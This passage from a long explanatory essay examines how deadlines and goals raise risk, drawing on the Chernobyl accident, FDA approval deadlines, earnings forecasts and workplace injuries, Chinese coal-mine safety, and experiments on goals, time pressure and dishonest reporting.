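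The court also had an interest in blaming individuals. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Director, 2 Aides Get 10 Years in Labor Camp* reports the sentences on Bryukhanov and two assistants. Shteynberg's commission gives no motive for the missing test but independently confirms that nobody had completed it.

The Politburo record gives some evidence of this pressure. Shcherbina said that Bryukhanov received double salary for meeting the station's electricity quota, and that other employees' pay also depended on output. These payments rewarded him for running reactors, not for accepting new ones, though a new reactor would allow more output. A. G. Meshkov, a deputy head of the ministry that developed the RBMK, told the same meeting that building one reactor a year was "exhausting for the people". Bryukhanov complained that one person should not have to manage construction, housing and operation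 together.

### The turbine run-down test

A reactor's fuel needs cooling even after the chain reaction stops. If Chernobyl lost outside electricity, diesel generators would power the cooling pumps, but Chernobyl Gallery reports that the generators needed 60 to 75 seconds to reach full speed. The designers planned to cover most of this gap with the heavy turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops and can drive a generator as it slows. Calculations suggested that this could power the pumps for about 45 seconds.

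Two of the emergency system's three parts used compressed gas to force water into the core, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The third used pumps powered by the slowing turbine.

Engineers tried the arrangement on Unit 3 in 1982, but the generator could not supply suitable current for long enough, and the equipment that regulated its magnetic field needed improving. The people in charge therefore knew that the method had failed when Unit 4 entered service the following year. They accepted the risk that one part of the emergency cooling might not work for the first minute or so after a loss of power.

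Other RBMK reactors shared that hazard. Shteynberg's commission found that nobody had properly tested this emergency mode before RBMK reactors entered commercial operation. The first of them started in 1973, so a deadline at the end of 1983 cannot explain the omission across the whole series, though the deadline may explain why nobody held back Unit 4 for proper testing.

### Why waiting made the test more dangerous

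After the acceptance, the engineers repeated the test of the run-down system with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985, again without satisfactory results. Neither attempt ended in disaster, so an unfinished test did not by itself make an explosion likely.

WISE asks why they did not try again immediately. This was probably partly because the reactor was now producing electricity. Engineers can repeat a test as soon as they have repaired the equipment if the reactor has not yet entered service, but after that each attempt interrupts production. Shcherbina told the Politburo that the staff had arranged the 1986 test to coincide with a shutdown for scheduled repairs, after more than two years of operation.

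By then the reactor had become harder to control. Water in an RBMK absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. When the water boils away, the reaction can speed up, which boils more water. The void coefficient measures the strength of this effect, which depends on the age of the fuel. Operators put extra absorbers in the core when the fuel is fresh and later remove most of them.

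In Chernobyl's first reactor, the measured coefficient was −0.16 in units of reactivity with 215 extra absorbers, so steam tended to slow the reaction a little. After the fuel had burned for some time and only 39 absorbers remained, the coefficient was +4.9, so steam strongly accelerated the reaction. The IAEA's advisers add that an RBMK was much easier to control at low power during its first start-up than after it had been running, because it did not yet contain xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and builds up unevenly.

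A test in December 1983 would therefore probably have been much safer than the same test in April 1986. The deadline may have moved the test from a fresh core to an old one, which would be a stronger connection between the acceptance and the accident than the test's lateness alone. Nobody seems to have considered this effect of the delay, since the staff regarded the test as mainly electrical.

A rule that the test had to succeed before Unit 4 could open might have kept the reactor idle for a long time, because the equipment was still not good enough in 1985. If the reactor had not been supplying the grid, the engineers could perhaps have solved the problem in months, or the ministry could have bought faster diesel generators. Otherwise, officials would have had to justify leaving a finished reactor unused while similar reactors ran without the same protection.

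### The design and the grid's request

None of this explains why the explosion was possible. The IAEA's advisers later put much more weight on the reactor's design than they had in their first report, in 1986. They stressed the void coefficient and a fault in the control rods, whose lower ends carried graphite. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite displaced water at the bottom of the core and briefly increased the reaction there. An emergency shutdown could therefore increase the reaction before reducing it, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

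At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April, 36 seconds after the test began, an operator pressed the emergency button, and the reactor exploded within seconds. The advisers think the rods were probably a decisive factor, though they are not certain what started the power surge. A better acceptance procedure might have found these faults if independent experts had reviewed the whole design, but completing the turbine test would not have corrected them.

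The physical effect of the run-down is disputed. The advisers say that the slowing pumps reduced the flow of water and helped to start the surge. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, disagreed in an article for Nuclear Engineering International, where he put the fall in flow at 10 percent over the 36 seconds. Shteynberg's commission thought that a similar accident could have happened without the test. If an automatic system had cut the reactor's power on an ordinary day, the reactor could have become similarly unstable about an hour later, even with its operators following the rules.

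A longer-term schedule may have influenced the choice of reactor. In 1966 the Soviet government approved a plan for 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, and Chernobyl's planners later compared three designs, of which the RBMK had the worst engineering and economic figures. The ministries chose a gas-cooled reactor in 1968 but changed to the RBMK in 1969 because its equipment was easier to obtain. According to WISE, however, a leading scientist recommended the RBMK in 1972 as both the safest and the cheapest. The first account suggests that the plan favoured whatever factories could deliver soonest, although the recorded reason is availability, with no mention of a date.

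The delay on 25 April, the day before the accident, had a separate cause: at 14:00 the controller of the Kiev power grid asked the station to postpone the test. The staff did not resume reducing power until 23:10, and during those nine hours the reactor ran at about half power with its emergency cooling disconnected. According to WISE, the night shift that took over at midnight had fewer experienced operators, and nobody had prepared them for the test.

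At 00:28 the power fell almost to zero. The operators could raise it only to about 200 megawatts of heat, well below the 700 in the test plan, but went ahead with the test. Shteynberg's commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, but nobody had yet done the calculations to confirm this.

WISE suggests that the grid needed Unit 4 that afternoon to meet the production plan for April. If so, a monthly deadline contributed to the accident, as well as a yearly one. The IAEA's chronology records the controller's request but not the reason for it, and a grid controller may ask for more power simply to meet demand.

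### Other reactors and other shortcuts

In 1983 engineers at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, discovered the fault in the control rods. The chief designer informed the other stations and promised to correct it, but did not. Ignalina's first reactor joined the grid on 31 December, the day Bryukhanov is said to have signed his certificate. The timing suggests that the year-end deadline may have contributed to the inaction, but the IAEA's advisers give another reason: many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. The fault also remained uncorrected for more than two years after the deadline, though no acceptance was then at stake.

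At Balakovo, on the Volga, escaping steam killed 14 people in June 1985 while workers were preparing the station's first reactor for service. The usual explanation is haste by inexperienced staff. The reactor joined the grid that December, which fits the pattern of the other stations, but the deaths came six months before year-end, so the evidence supports haste as a cause better than it supports any particular deadline.

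Chernobyl's builders took shortcuts before Unit 4 existed. LB.ua (2026) reports that the station received defective pipes for a water system in February 1976, and that Bryukhanov sent them to the assembly workshop when he should have returned them to the factory. The KGB, the Soviet security service, informed regional officials about this. Returning the pipes would have taken time, but replacements could also have been hard to find or just as bad, so shortage may explain the decision better than haste.

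### Year-end rushes in market economies

Practices much like storming also existed in the West. American government agencies usually lose money they have not spent by the end of the financial year, which gives them a reason to spend it quickly. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney, in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), found that federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average week during the rest of it, or almost 9 percent of the annual total. Computer projects that agencies bought in that last week also received substantially lower quality ratings.

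One agency could carry unspent money for computer projects into the next year, and its year-end rush to spend was small. This suggests that the expiry date causes much of the rush at other agencies, though a single agency may differ from the others in many ways.

Paul Oyer found a similar pattern in manufacturers' sales, which were higher at the end of their financial year and lower at the start of the next (*Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, 1998). The pattern also appears in firms whose year does not end in December, so Christmas cannot explain it. Oyer attributes it to contracts that, like Soviet bonuses, reward salespeople and executives for reaching an annual figure. Regulators can also bunch decisions, including drug approvals, before deadlines.

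These studies measure contracts and sales, and a poor computer system rarely causes deaths. But Western owners can also have a financial reason to start a dangerous plant in December. The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, entered commercial service on 30 December 1978, and critics accused its owners of hurrying to claim tax benefits for that year. Its core partly melted three months later after a valve stuck open and the operators misread their instruments, though neither failure clearly depended on the start date.

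The Soviet system was probably distinctive in how few people could refuse a hurried product. An American manager who ships bad machines on the last day of the year may get them back in January, and an electricity company needs a licence from a regulator that does not share its sales target. A Soviet factory often had to take what its supplier sent. The IAEA's advisers concluded that Soviet nuclear regulators had not been able "to counter pressures for production". Until shortly before the Chernobyl accident, the office that supervised nuclear safety had been a division of the ministry that developed the RBMK reactor.

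## Statistical studies: whether harm rises around deadlines and political dates

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale, has had deadlines for reviewing drug companies' applications. It accepted them in return for Congress allowing it to charge the companies fees. Politicians and companies set these deadlines for reasons outside the science, though the dates are unrelated to anniversaries. They are much easier to study than launch dates because the FDA has approved hundreds of drugs, some just before the deadline and some long before or after it, and doctors report side effects for years afterwards. Researchers can therefore count the hurried decisions that turned out well, which accident inquiries miss.

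### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Important new drugs had a six-month deadline. Once it applied, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the chance fell twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. Ordinary drugs had a 12-month deadline until 1997, when Congress shortened it to ten, and the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth. It is hard to explain that shift by anything except the deadline.

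Whether the rush harmed patients is much less certain. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14 percent of drugs approved near the deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label. The FDA then found mistakes in their data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records were missing "a whole bunch". His corrected rates were 15 percent for the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent for the 226 others.

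The correction reduced the ratio from nearly five to three. Fifteen percent of 88 is about 13 drugs, whereas four or five would be expected at the other drugs' rate. The excess is therefore only eight or nine drugs, so four or five errors can change the result a lot.

The 2012 paper covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the company's experience and the novelty of the treatment. For drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, the odds of a later black box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The second figure is very imprecise, since its standard error implies that the true multiple could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32.

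Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had disputed the 2008 result, disputed this one too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the 2012 data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. When they cleaned the data and added such variables, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Both the FDA and Carpenter, who had published the disputed finding, had an interest in the outcome.

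Nicholas Downing's team later found a smaller effect than Carpenter had. PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* reports that safety events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near the deadline (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). The estimate came from about 220 drugs, 52 of which the FDA had approved within 60 days of the deadline, according to a BMJ blog post. Downing's team used a looser definition of harm than Carpenter did. Of the 123 events they counted, 59 were only safety communications and three were withdrawals. They probably also studied many of the same drugs as Carpenter, so this is only a partial replication.

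The main rival explanation is that difficult drugs are riskier and take longer to review. If the FDA approves the easy ones early, the drugs left near the deadline will look worse even if nobody hurries. Recent evidence gives this some support. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), studied 260 drugs approved after October 2013. When a review had lasted more than 400 days, the FDA took its first safety action in about a sixth of the time it otherwise took. Most of those reviews had run past the deadline, so a last-minute rush to meet it is an unlikely cause. They had probably taken so long because reviewers already had doubts.

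Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from the label. Near the end of a review, FDA staff settle the wording on doses, warnings and patients who should not take the drug. In a 2003 government survey, staff complained of having to "rush to finalize drug labels". The black box result fits this explanation well, because a black box warning corrects a label. If they are right, a few more weeks could have made some drugs safer without keeping them off the market. Less outside advice may also have contributed. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an expert committee, but this effect was significantly stronger just before the deadline in only one of two models.

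The deadlines probably did some harm, though perhaps much less than first estimated. They also brought patients new treatments sooner, and the companies' fees helped pay for more reviewers. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the net effect may have been good.

### Approvals before the end of the year

Drug regulators also hurry before dates nobody has told them to meet. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 American approvals and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. December accounted for 15 percent of the American approvals and 21 percent of the others, when an even spread would give about 8 percent. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. The pattern resembles storming in Soviet factories, except that no bonus depended on it. The FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September,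 so a formal quota would have produced a rush in September.

American approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, but approvals elsewhere did not. Approvals in Asia rose in the week before the Lunar New Year, except in countries that do not celebrate it. Regulators seem to want to finish pending work before a holiday.

Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. This increase is clearly statistically significant in the European data but narrowly misses the usual threshold in the American data. Drugs approved at the end of a month had just over 20 percent more reports in the American data, a clear effect, and about 8 percent more in the European data, a weaker one. Drugs approved just before Thanksgiving also had more reports in the United States but not in Europe.

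Cohen and colleagues tested several explanations other than haste. December drugs were no more novel than others and had not spent longer under review, which suggests that regulators were not saving their hardest cases for December. Drugs whose applications would normally have come due in December had no more adverse reports than the rest, which suggests that companies were not timing risky applications to arrive at a busy moment. The excess appeared only in drugs that the FDA approved in December. It was also larger in years when December had a larger share of approvals, as the haste theory predicts. When that share was 9 percentage points higher, reports per December drug in the United States rose by 10 percent.

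The weakest part of the study is its measure of harm. Popular drugs collect more reports because more people take them, and each report records a suspicion, which may be wrong. The American results hold after controlling for how widely each drug was used, which helps. The dates outside the United States are also a problem, because the researchers used the day a drug was first listed as registered or launched. Companies decide when to launch, so part of the larger December surge abroad may have nothing to do with regulators.

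Cohen and colleagues estimate that the rush to approve drugs in December causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They base the lower figure on 77 December approvals in the United States and the European Union, with about 1,200 reports of adverse effects per drug. A 20 percent excess is roughly 18,500 extra reports, and 7.6 percent of American reports involve a death. They assume that the drug caused every one of those deaths and that haste caused every extra report, so the estimate is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a death toll. But many adverse effects go unreported, which would raise the true number.

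A year-end date is weaker than the deadlines in the earlier case records, since a regulator who misses it can approve the drug in January and nobody will complain, so the surge is more surprising. Cohen and colleagues propose holding December approvals for a final check after the holiday. Staff could then finish their pending work before the break, and someone would still review the result without rushing.

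### Profit forecasts and workplace injuries

Companies listed on American stock exchanges face a deadline every quarter, when investors compare their profits with analysts' forecasts. Even a small miss can sharply lower a company's share price. eBay's shares fell 22 percent after it missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent per share.

Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) compared injuries at firms that met or barely beat their earnings forecasts with injuries at firms that missed or comfortably beat them. They used American workplace records from 2002 to 2011, covering 868 firms and 35,350 yearly observations of individual workplaces. About one worker in 24 was injured in a year at firms that met or barely beat their forecasts, against one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider. The first rate is roughly 12 percent higher. MEC&F Expert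 Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017) puts the difference at 5 to 15 percent after controlling for other factors.

A general rise in business cannot easily explain this, because the firms that comfortably beat their forecasts should then have had the most injuries. Among firms that only just met their forecasts, Caskey and Ozel also found more injuries at those that had raised output per worker or cut optional spending, which includes training and supervision.

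But managers do not finish just above a forecast at random, and those who do may cut corners all year, whether or not a target is near. The injury figures are annual, so they cannot show whether accidents clustered in the last weeks before the accounts closed, which would be the clearest sign of a deadline effect. The results also probably understate the harm from pressure, because a firm that pushed its workers hard and still missed its forecast counts as one of the comparison firms.

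The analysts who set the forecasts may also make firms safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found that firms followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts' attention may restrain a firm for most of the year, even though its managers are tempted to hurry when a forecast is barely within reach.

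### Coal-mine deaths during political meetings

Each Chinese province holds annual "two sessions", the meetings of its legislature and of an advisory body. Provincial leaders want to avoid embarrassment during the meetings, and for many years the most likely embarrassment in a coal province was a mine disaster. Nie, Jiang and Wang (2013) examined monthly figures for each province from 2000 to 2010 and found significantly fewer coal-mine accidents and casualties during the meetings, after controlling for other calendar effects.

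This is the opposite of the result for drugs, and the date is plainly political. The main possible confounder is the Lunar New Year, when many miners go home. It usually falls close to the provincial meetings and moves between January and February, so simply adjusting for the month would not entirely remove its effect. The controls should remove much of it, since all of China shares the holiday but provinces hold their meetings on different dates.

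Officials could have lowered the number of reported deaths by making mines safer, closing them temporarily or concealing accidents. Nie and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to restricted production. Concealment is still possible, because officials have good reason to suppress bad news during a meeting. But hiding accidents does not reduce coal output, so if output fell along with deaths, and the output figures were accurate, at least part of the improvement was real. Researchers could also compare small accidents with large ones. One death is much easier to hide than thirty, so if concealment were the main cause, reports of small accidents should fall more.

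A halt prevents deaths only if the mines do not make up the lost work. Suppose a province's mines produce a million tonnes a month and ten miners die. The province cuts production by 40 percent for the month of the meetings, and six die. If output then returns to normal, the halt has saved four lives. If the mines produce an extra 400,000 tonnes the next month at the same level of safety, 14 miners die and the two-month total is 20, the same as without the halt. If rushing raises the death rate per tonne by a quarter, 17 or 18 miners die that month and the total rises to 23 or 24.

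Some evidence suggests that restarts are dangerous. China Labour Bulletin's *Coal mines hastily restart production to manage energy crisis* describes a familiar cycle in which the authorities stop all production after a major accident and later restart it without any real change. This happened in Guizhou province after an accident killed 16 people in December 2019, and more fatal accidents followed when mines there reopened in a hurry. These halts followed disasters and came during a coal shortage, so mines had more reason to rush than they would after a planned pause of a week or two. The account also starts from the accidents and does not count the restarts that went well.

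The best test would be to check whether deaths rise above normal in the weeks after the meetings, but this would be hard to do for recent years. Fewer than 1,000 people died in Chinese coal mines in 2014, and 225 died in 2020. The 2020 total works out to less than one death a month in a typical coal province, so a rise or fall around one meeting would be almost impossible to distinguish from chance.

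### Delivery or the absence of accidents

Drug reviewers and provincial officials both respond to a date, but they are judged differently. A drug reviewer has to produce a decision by the deadline. A week of lost coal production during the meetings hardly matters to a provincial official, but an explosion could end the official's career.

Suppose the chance of a serious mine accident is 5 percent in any month, including the month of the meetings, and an official who closes the mines loses 4 units through lower output. If an accident would normally mean a loss of 40 units for the official, closure avoids an expected loss of 2, so the mines stay open. If an accident during the meetings would mean a loss of 200, closure avoids an expected loss of 10, so the official closes them.

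Suppose a hurried approval adds a 5 percent chance of a drug scandal that would mean a loss of 200 units for the reviewer, while missing the deadline means a loss of 4. The expected loss from hurrying is 10, so the reviewer should wait. But if only one scandal in five comes to light before the reviewer changes jobs, the expected loss falls to 2, and the reviewer does better by approving on time. Such a delay is realistic, since the median time from approval to the first safety event in Downing's data was 4.2 years. A missed deadline is visible to everyone the next day. Cohen and colleagues add that a regulator gets credit for each approval but hardly any for a rejection, because nobody sees the harm the rejected drug would have done. These incentives may explain why the December rush produces extra approvals.

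The study of profit forecasts gives some evidence that changing the penalty changes behaviour. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel report that the link between profit forecasts and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and among firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In all three settings an injury is harder for managers to ignore. Unlike in the coal mines, the link did not reverse, probably because a firm cannot meet a profit forecast by shutting its factories.

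Mines differ from rockets in the same way. An idle mine can contribute to a successful political meeting, but a launch timed for the occasion has to go ahead to do so. Soviet officials in April 1967 surely did not want a cosmonaut to die while Brezhnev was meeting foreign communist leaders. Cancelling the Soyuz 1 launch would have prevented that, but it would also have left them with nothing to show.

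So the coal results should not be applied to a bridge or railway that Chinese officials want open by 1 October, the anniversary of the founding of the People's Republic. Their incentives are closer to the FDA's, because they have to deliver something by that day and faults in the concrete may not appear until their successors are in charge. A fair study would compare the later repairs and failures of projects that opened just before the anniversary with those of similar projects that opened at other times. It would have to allow for officials choosing projects that were nearly finished anyway. Counting accidents in the holiday week could give the wrong answer, because officials might hurry the builders all summer and then order every site to stop work for the celebrations.

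## Experiments: what goals and deadlines do to risk-taking

A launch date gives people a target they can miss and less time to think. Real programmes combine the two, so we can't tell from the records of R101 or Challenger which did more harm. Experimenters can separate them by randomly assigning some volunteers a goal with plenty of time and others a time limit with no goal. But most of these volunteers are students playing for a few euros, and the experimenters don't need anyone to meet the goal.

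### Goals and gambles

The management researchers Richard Larrick, Chip Heath and George Wu found that people with a specific, challenging goal chose riskier gambles than people trying to do their best. They suggest this happens because people measure success from the goal, so anything below it feels like a loss, and each further step below it hurts less than the one before.

Suppose a volunteer can take €80 for certain or toss a coin for either €100 or €55. The coin toss is worth €77.50 on average, so a cautious person takes the €80. But if the volunteer has a goal of €100, taking the €80 guarantees a €20 shortfall, while the coin toss gives an even chance of meeting the goal or falling €45 short. If disappointment grows with the square root of the shortfall, falling €45 short feels only one and a half times as bad as falling €20 short. The volunteer then tosses the coin, because a 50% chance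 of the larger shortfall is better than the certainty of the smaller one. With a goal of €75, the volunteer would take the €80, because it meets the goal.

In the rocket example, a holiday brought the launch forward only if someone would be penalized for missing it. In the experiments, a goal alone is enough to make people take more risk, provided it is slightly beyond what the safe option can deliver.

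Gambling can also be the right choice if reaching the goal matters enough. Jarecki and Rieskamp, in *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals*, studied people who had to reach a minimum total in a limited number of choices, such as $100 in five choices. A hypothetical person with $70 and one choice left must choose between a certain $20 and a 30 percent chance of $40. The gamble is worth only $12 on average, but it is the only way to reach $100. With $85, the same person should take the $20. So a volunteer who takes more risk to reach a goal is not necessarily making a mistake, and neither is an engineer who does so when the programme will end if it misses its date.

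### False claims after a near miss

People can also falsely claim to have met a goal. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 undergraduates seven rounds of a word game, with one minute per round to make words from seven letters. They asked one group to do its best. They gave a second group a goal of nine words a round, which about one in ten people had managed in a trial run. Members of a third group had the same goal and earned $2 each time they met it.

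The students then checked their own work with dictionaries. They had at least 25 minutes, and the experimenters left the room. For each round they marked whether they had made nine valid words, and the paid group took its winnings from an envelope of dollar bills. Words and claims went into separate boxes, so the students thought nobody could compare them. But each student's last set of letters was unique, which let the researchers match the words to the claims.

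| | Do your best | Goal | Goal with pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with nine valid words | 12.0% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Rounds in which students claimed nine | 13.5% | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| Students who made at least one false claim | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims after making eight words | 14.8% | 34.5% | 48.5% |

The goal alone roughly doubled the share of students who made a false claim. The share was higher still in the group that also had money at stake, but the difference between the two goal groups was not statistically significant. Some of the false claims could have been miscounts, but careless students should overlook a success about as often as they invent one, and the two errors were about equally common only in the group without a goal.

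Students who lied usually exaggerated by a small amount. Those who made both honest and false reports averaged 5.0 valid words in rounds they admitted failing and 7.5 in rounds they falsely claimed to have passed. Every student could have taken all the money, but only one took a dollar for a round without claiming to have succeeded in it. Students seem to have needed to make the false report before they could take the payment.

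This supports the guess that Soviet officials were most tempted to sign for a new reactor when it was nearly ready in December. An engineer who has finished nine tests out of ten is in much the same position as a student with eight words. The students had plenty of time to count, so hurry cannot explain their false claims, and giving people longer to fill in a certificate would not necessarily make them more honest.

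The setting made lying easy, however, because each student worked alone and anonymously and a false claim hurt nobody. Schweitzer and colleagues accept that goals may not increase dishonesty where other people can see the work. Many people can see the work on a rocket, but colleagues are not always a safeguard, since the managers in the defence company's liars' club covered for each other. An engineer who thought that a false signature might kill a crew would presumably hesitate more than a student with $2 at stake.

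### Failing to notice or deciding to go on

In December 1970, for the experiment reported in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), Darley and Batson had students at Princeton Theological Seminary walk one at a time to another building to record a short talk. An assistant told some of the students that they were late, some that the recording room was ready for them, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. The researchers had placed a man along the route, slumped in a doorway, and he coughed twice and groaned as each student passed.

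Among the 40 students, 5 of the 8 with time to spare (63 percent) offered some kind of help, as did 10 of the 22 who were due immediately (45 percent) and 1 of the 10 who were late (10 percent). The overall effect of hurry was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. One more helper would have doubled the rate in the late group.

About half the students were going to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. Of these students, 53 percent helped, compared with 29 percent of those with another topic. The experiment is famous partly because this difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was small enough that it could easily have missed a real effect.

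For launches, the interviews afterwards are more relevant than the percentages. Almost all the students remembered the man and agreed, on reflection, that he might have needed help. Some had not seen whether to stop as a moral choice when they passed him. Others had apparently decided not to stop and arrived looking anxious. Darley and Batson think these students were torn between their duty to the man and their duty to the assistant, who was relying on them to arrive on time.

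Investigators disagree about accidents in the same way. Vaughan thought NASA's managers had sincerely stopped seeing the damaged seals as a danger, while others thought they had knowingly gambled. The seminary experiment suggests that people in the same hurry can react in either way. A stranger's remark about the time was enough pressure to affect what the students did, although the recording did not matter to anyone. Nedelin's staff were under far more pressure, with a marshal sitting beside the missile. But the students' choice was easier to get wrong, because the man might have been drunk or resting, and he told anyone who asked that he would be all right.

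Douglas Wiegmann, Juliana Goh and David O'Hare (2002) had pilots in a flight simulator fly cross-country by sight and meet bad weather either early or late in the trip. The pilots who met the weather early flew further into it and judged it to be better than the others did. If pilots carried on because they had invested so much in the flight, those who were nearly there would have been the most reluctant to turn back. More experienced pilots turned back sooner.

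This suggests that plan continuation comes at least partly from misreading the danger, not only from wanting to arrive. It also suggests that expertise may help, which most laboratory studies don't test. However, the pilots in the simulator were in no physical danger and had no passengers or employer waiting for them. Experience may also help less with a rocket in new conditions than with bad weather, because pilots meet bad weather many times, while nobody had flown Challenger's seals at that temperature before.

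### Risky choices against the clock

Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011), in *Tempus Fugit*, tested whether hurrying people changes their willingness to take risks. They gave 176 students in Amsterdam pairs of bets and allowed either four seconds or a minute for each choice. The hurried students typically took a little over two seconds and the others nearly six.

When the students could only win, time pressure made little difference. They chose a certain sum over a gamble of the same average value 74 percent of the time without pressure and 72 percent with it. When they could only lose, for example when choosing between a certain loss of €10 and an even chance of losing €20, time pressure made them more cautious, and the share who took the certain loss rose from 47 to 60 percent.

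Missing a launch date resembles a certain loss, and launching an unready rocket resembles a gamble that might avoid it. By that analogy, a hurried director would be more willing to accept the delay. But bets that mixed gains and losses gave a different result. In one pair, the first bet had an 85 percent chance of losing €11 and a 15 percent chance of losing €14. The second had an 85 percent chance of losing €17 and a 15 percent chance of winning €8. The second is worse by €1.80 on average, but only it offers a chance of a gain. Students chose bets like the second 28 percent of the time without time pressure and 47 percent with it. When the screen also showed each bet's average value, they chose them 10 percent of the time without pressure and 41 percent with it.

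In other pairs, one option guaranteed a small gain and the other was better on average but carried some chance of a loss. Time pressure made the students more likely to refuse the better bet. Kocher and colleagues suggest that people short of time choose whichever option is more likely to leave them at or above some target, which here was zero. This resembles March and Shapira's idea that managers focus on targets more than on probabilities. A launch director's choice would then depend heavily on what counts as zero. If success means flying by the holiday, only a launch can succeed, but if it means not losing a crew, delay is the safe choice. Gong, Wang and Ma similarly found that time pressure made people's choices depend more on how the options were framed.

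The published version of the Amsterdam work, *Tempus fugit*, added a second experiment and reached the same conclusions. Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017) reached different conclusions in a much larger project, *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, with four experiments and about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Some participants had to choose within seven seconds, while others had to wait seven or 20 seconds before answering. The hurried group gambled more often to avoid a loss than those who waited (53 percent of the time against 46 percent), and less often for a gain.

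The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the comparison groups differed. The Amsterdam students without time pressure could answer whenever they liked, whereas Kirchler and colleagues made their unhurried volunteers wait. One of the Austrian experiments included a third group with no time limit and no compulsory wait. When facing losses, this group and the hurried group both gambled 45 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the group that had to wait. So the wait, rather than the hurry, had changed people's choices. The hurry may also have been too mild to matter, since the seven-second limit was longer than the Amsterdam students usually took without one.

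If a forced wait makes people less inclined to gamble their way out of a loss, that slightly supports the proposal to hold December drug approvals until after the holiday, though the wait in the experiment lasted only 20 seconds. People who had to wait also gambled less for a gain, 59 percent of the time compared with 64 percent for those with no time limit and no wait.

Some apparent changes in risk-taking may only be mistakes. Suppose a calm person picks the safer of two options nine times in ten, and hurry turns one choice in five into a coin toss. The share of risky choices rises from 10 to 18 percent, although the person likes risk no more than before. Someone who usually prefers the risky option would seem more cautious for the same reason. Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, found more risky choices under time pressure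 and attributed them to this kind of inconsistency. Random errors can't explain the Amsterdam results for losses, because they would have pulled the share of safe choices towards 50 percent instead of raising it to 60. But on a launch pad, inconsistency could be more dangerous than a taste for risk, and the person who told a colleague to go ahead and reset the R-16's switch was probably not choosing to gamble.

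The wider literature is just as divided. Belli and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, collected 213 results from 83 papers, covering 65,574 people. Time pressure increased risk-taking in 38.5 percent of the results and reduced it in 61.5 percent. A count like this ignores how large each effect was, so it does not mean that hurry generally makes people careful. (A summary of the paper on the website Consumer Researcher gives the two percentages the other way round.)

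Belli and colleagues found that time pressure led to less risk-taking when people had read a description of the odds than when they had learned the odds from experience. They suggest this is because people who read about a rare disaster tend to overestimate its chance. Shuttle managers had learned about foam and seals largely from flights that returned safely, so experiments with written odds may make hurried people look more cautious than those managers were.

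The volunteers also differ from the people who run launches in how they came to be under pressure. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018), in *Risk, Time Pressure, and Selection Effects*, had 379 people make risky choices both with and without a tight time limit. Those who ran out of time also chose differently from the rest when there was no tight limit, so discarding late answers biases the results. Selection also occurs outside the laboratory, because people choose their jobs partly by how well they cope with deadlines. A launch director has usually spent decades in such work and won promotion by meeting dates. That person may think more clearly under pressure than a student does, but may also find it harder to miss a deadline.

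### The dispute over goal-setting

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham have defended goals for decades. Their 1990 review covered nearly 400 studies, in which people with a specific, difficult goal generally worked harder and achieved more than people trying to do their best. The tasks ranged from solving puzzles to sewing, drilling and welding. Locke and Latham add that the person must be committed to the goal, be able to reach it and have no other goal that conflicts with it.

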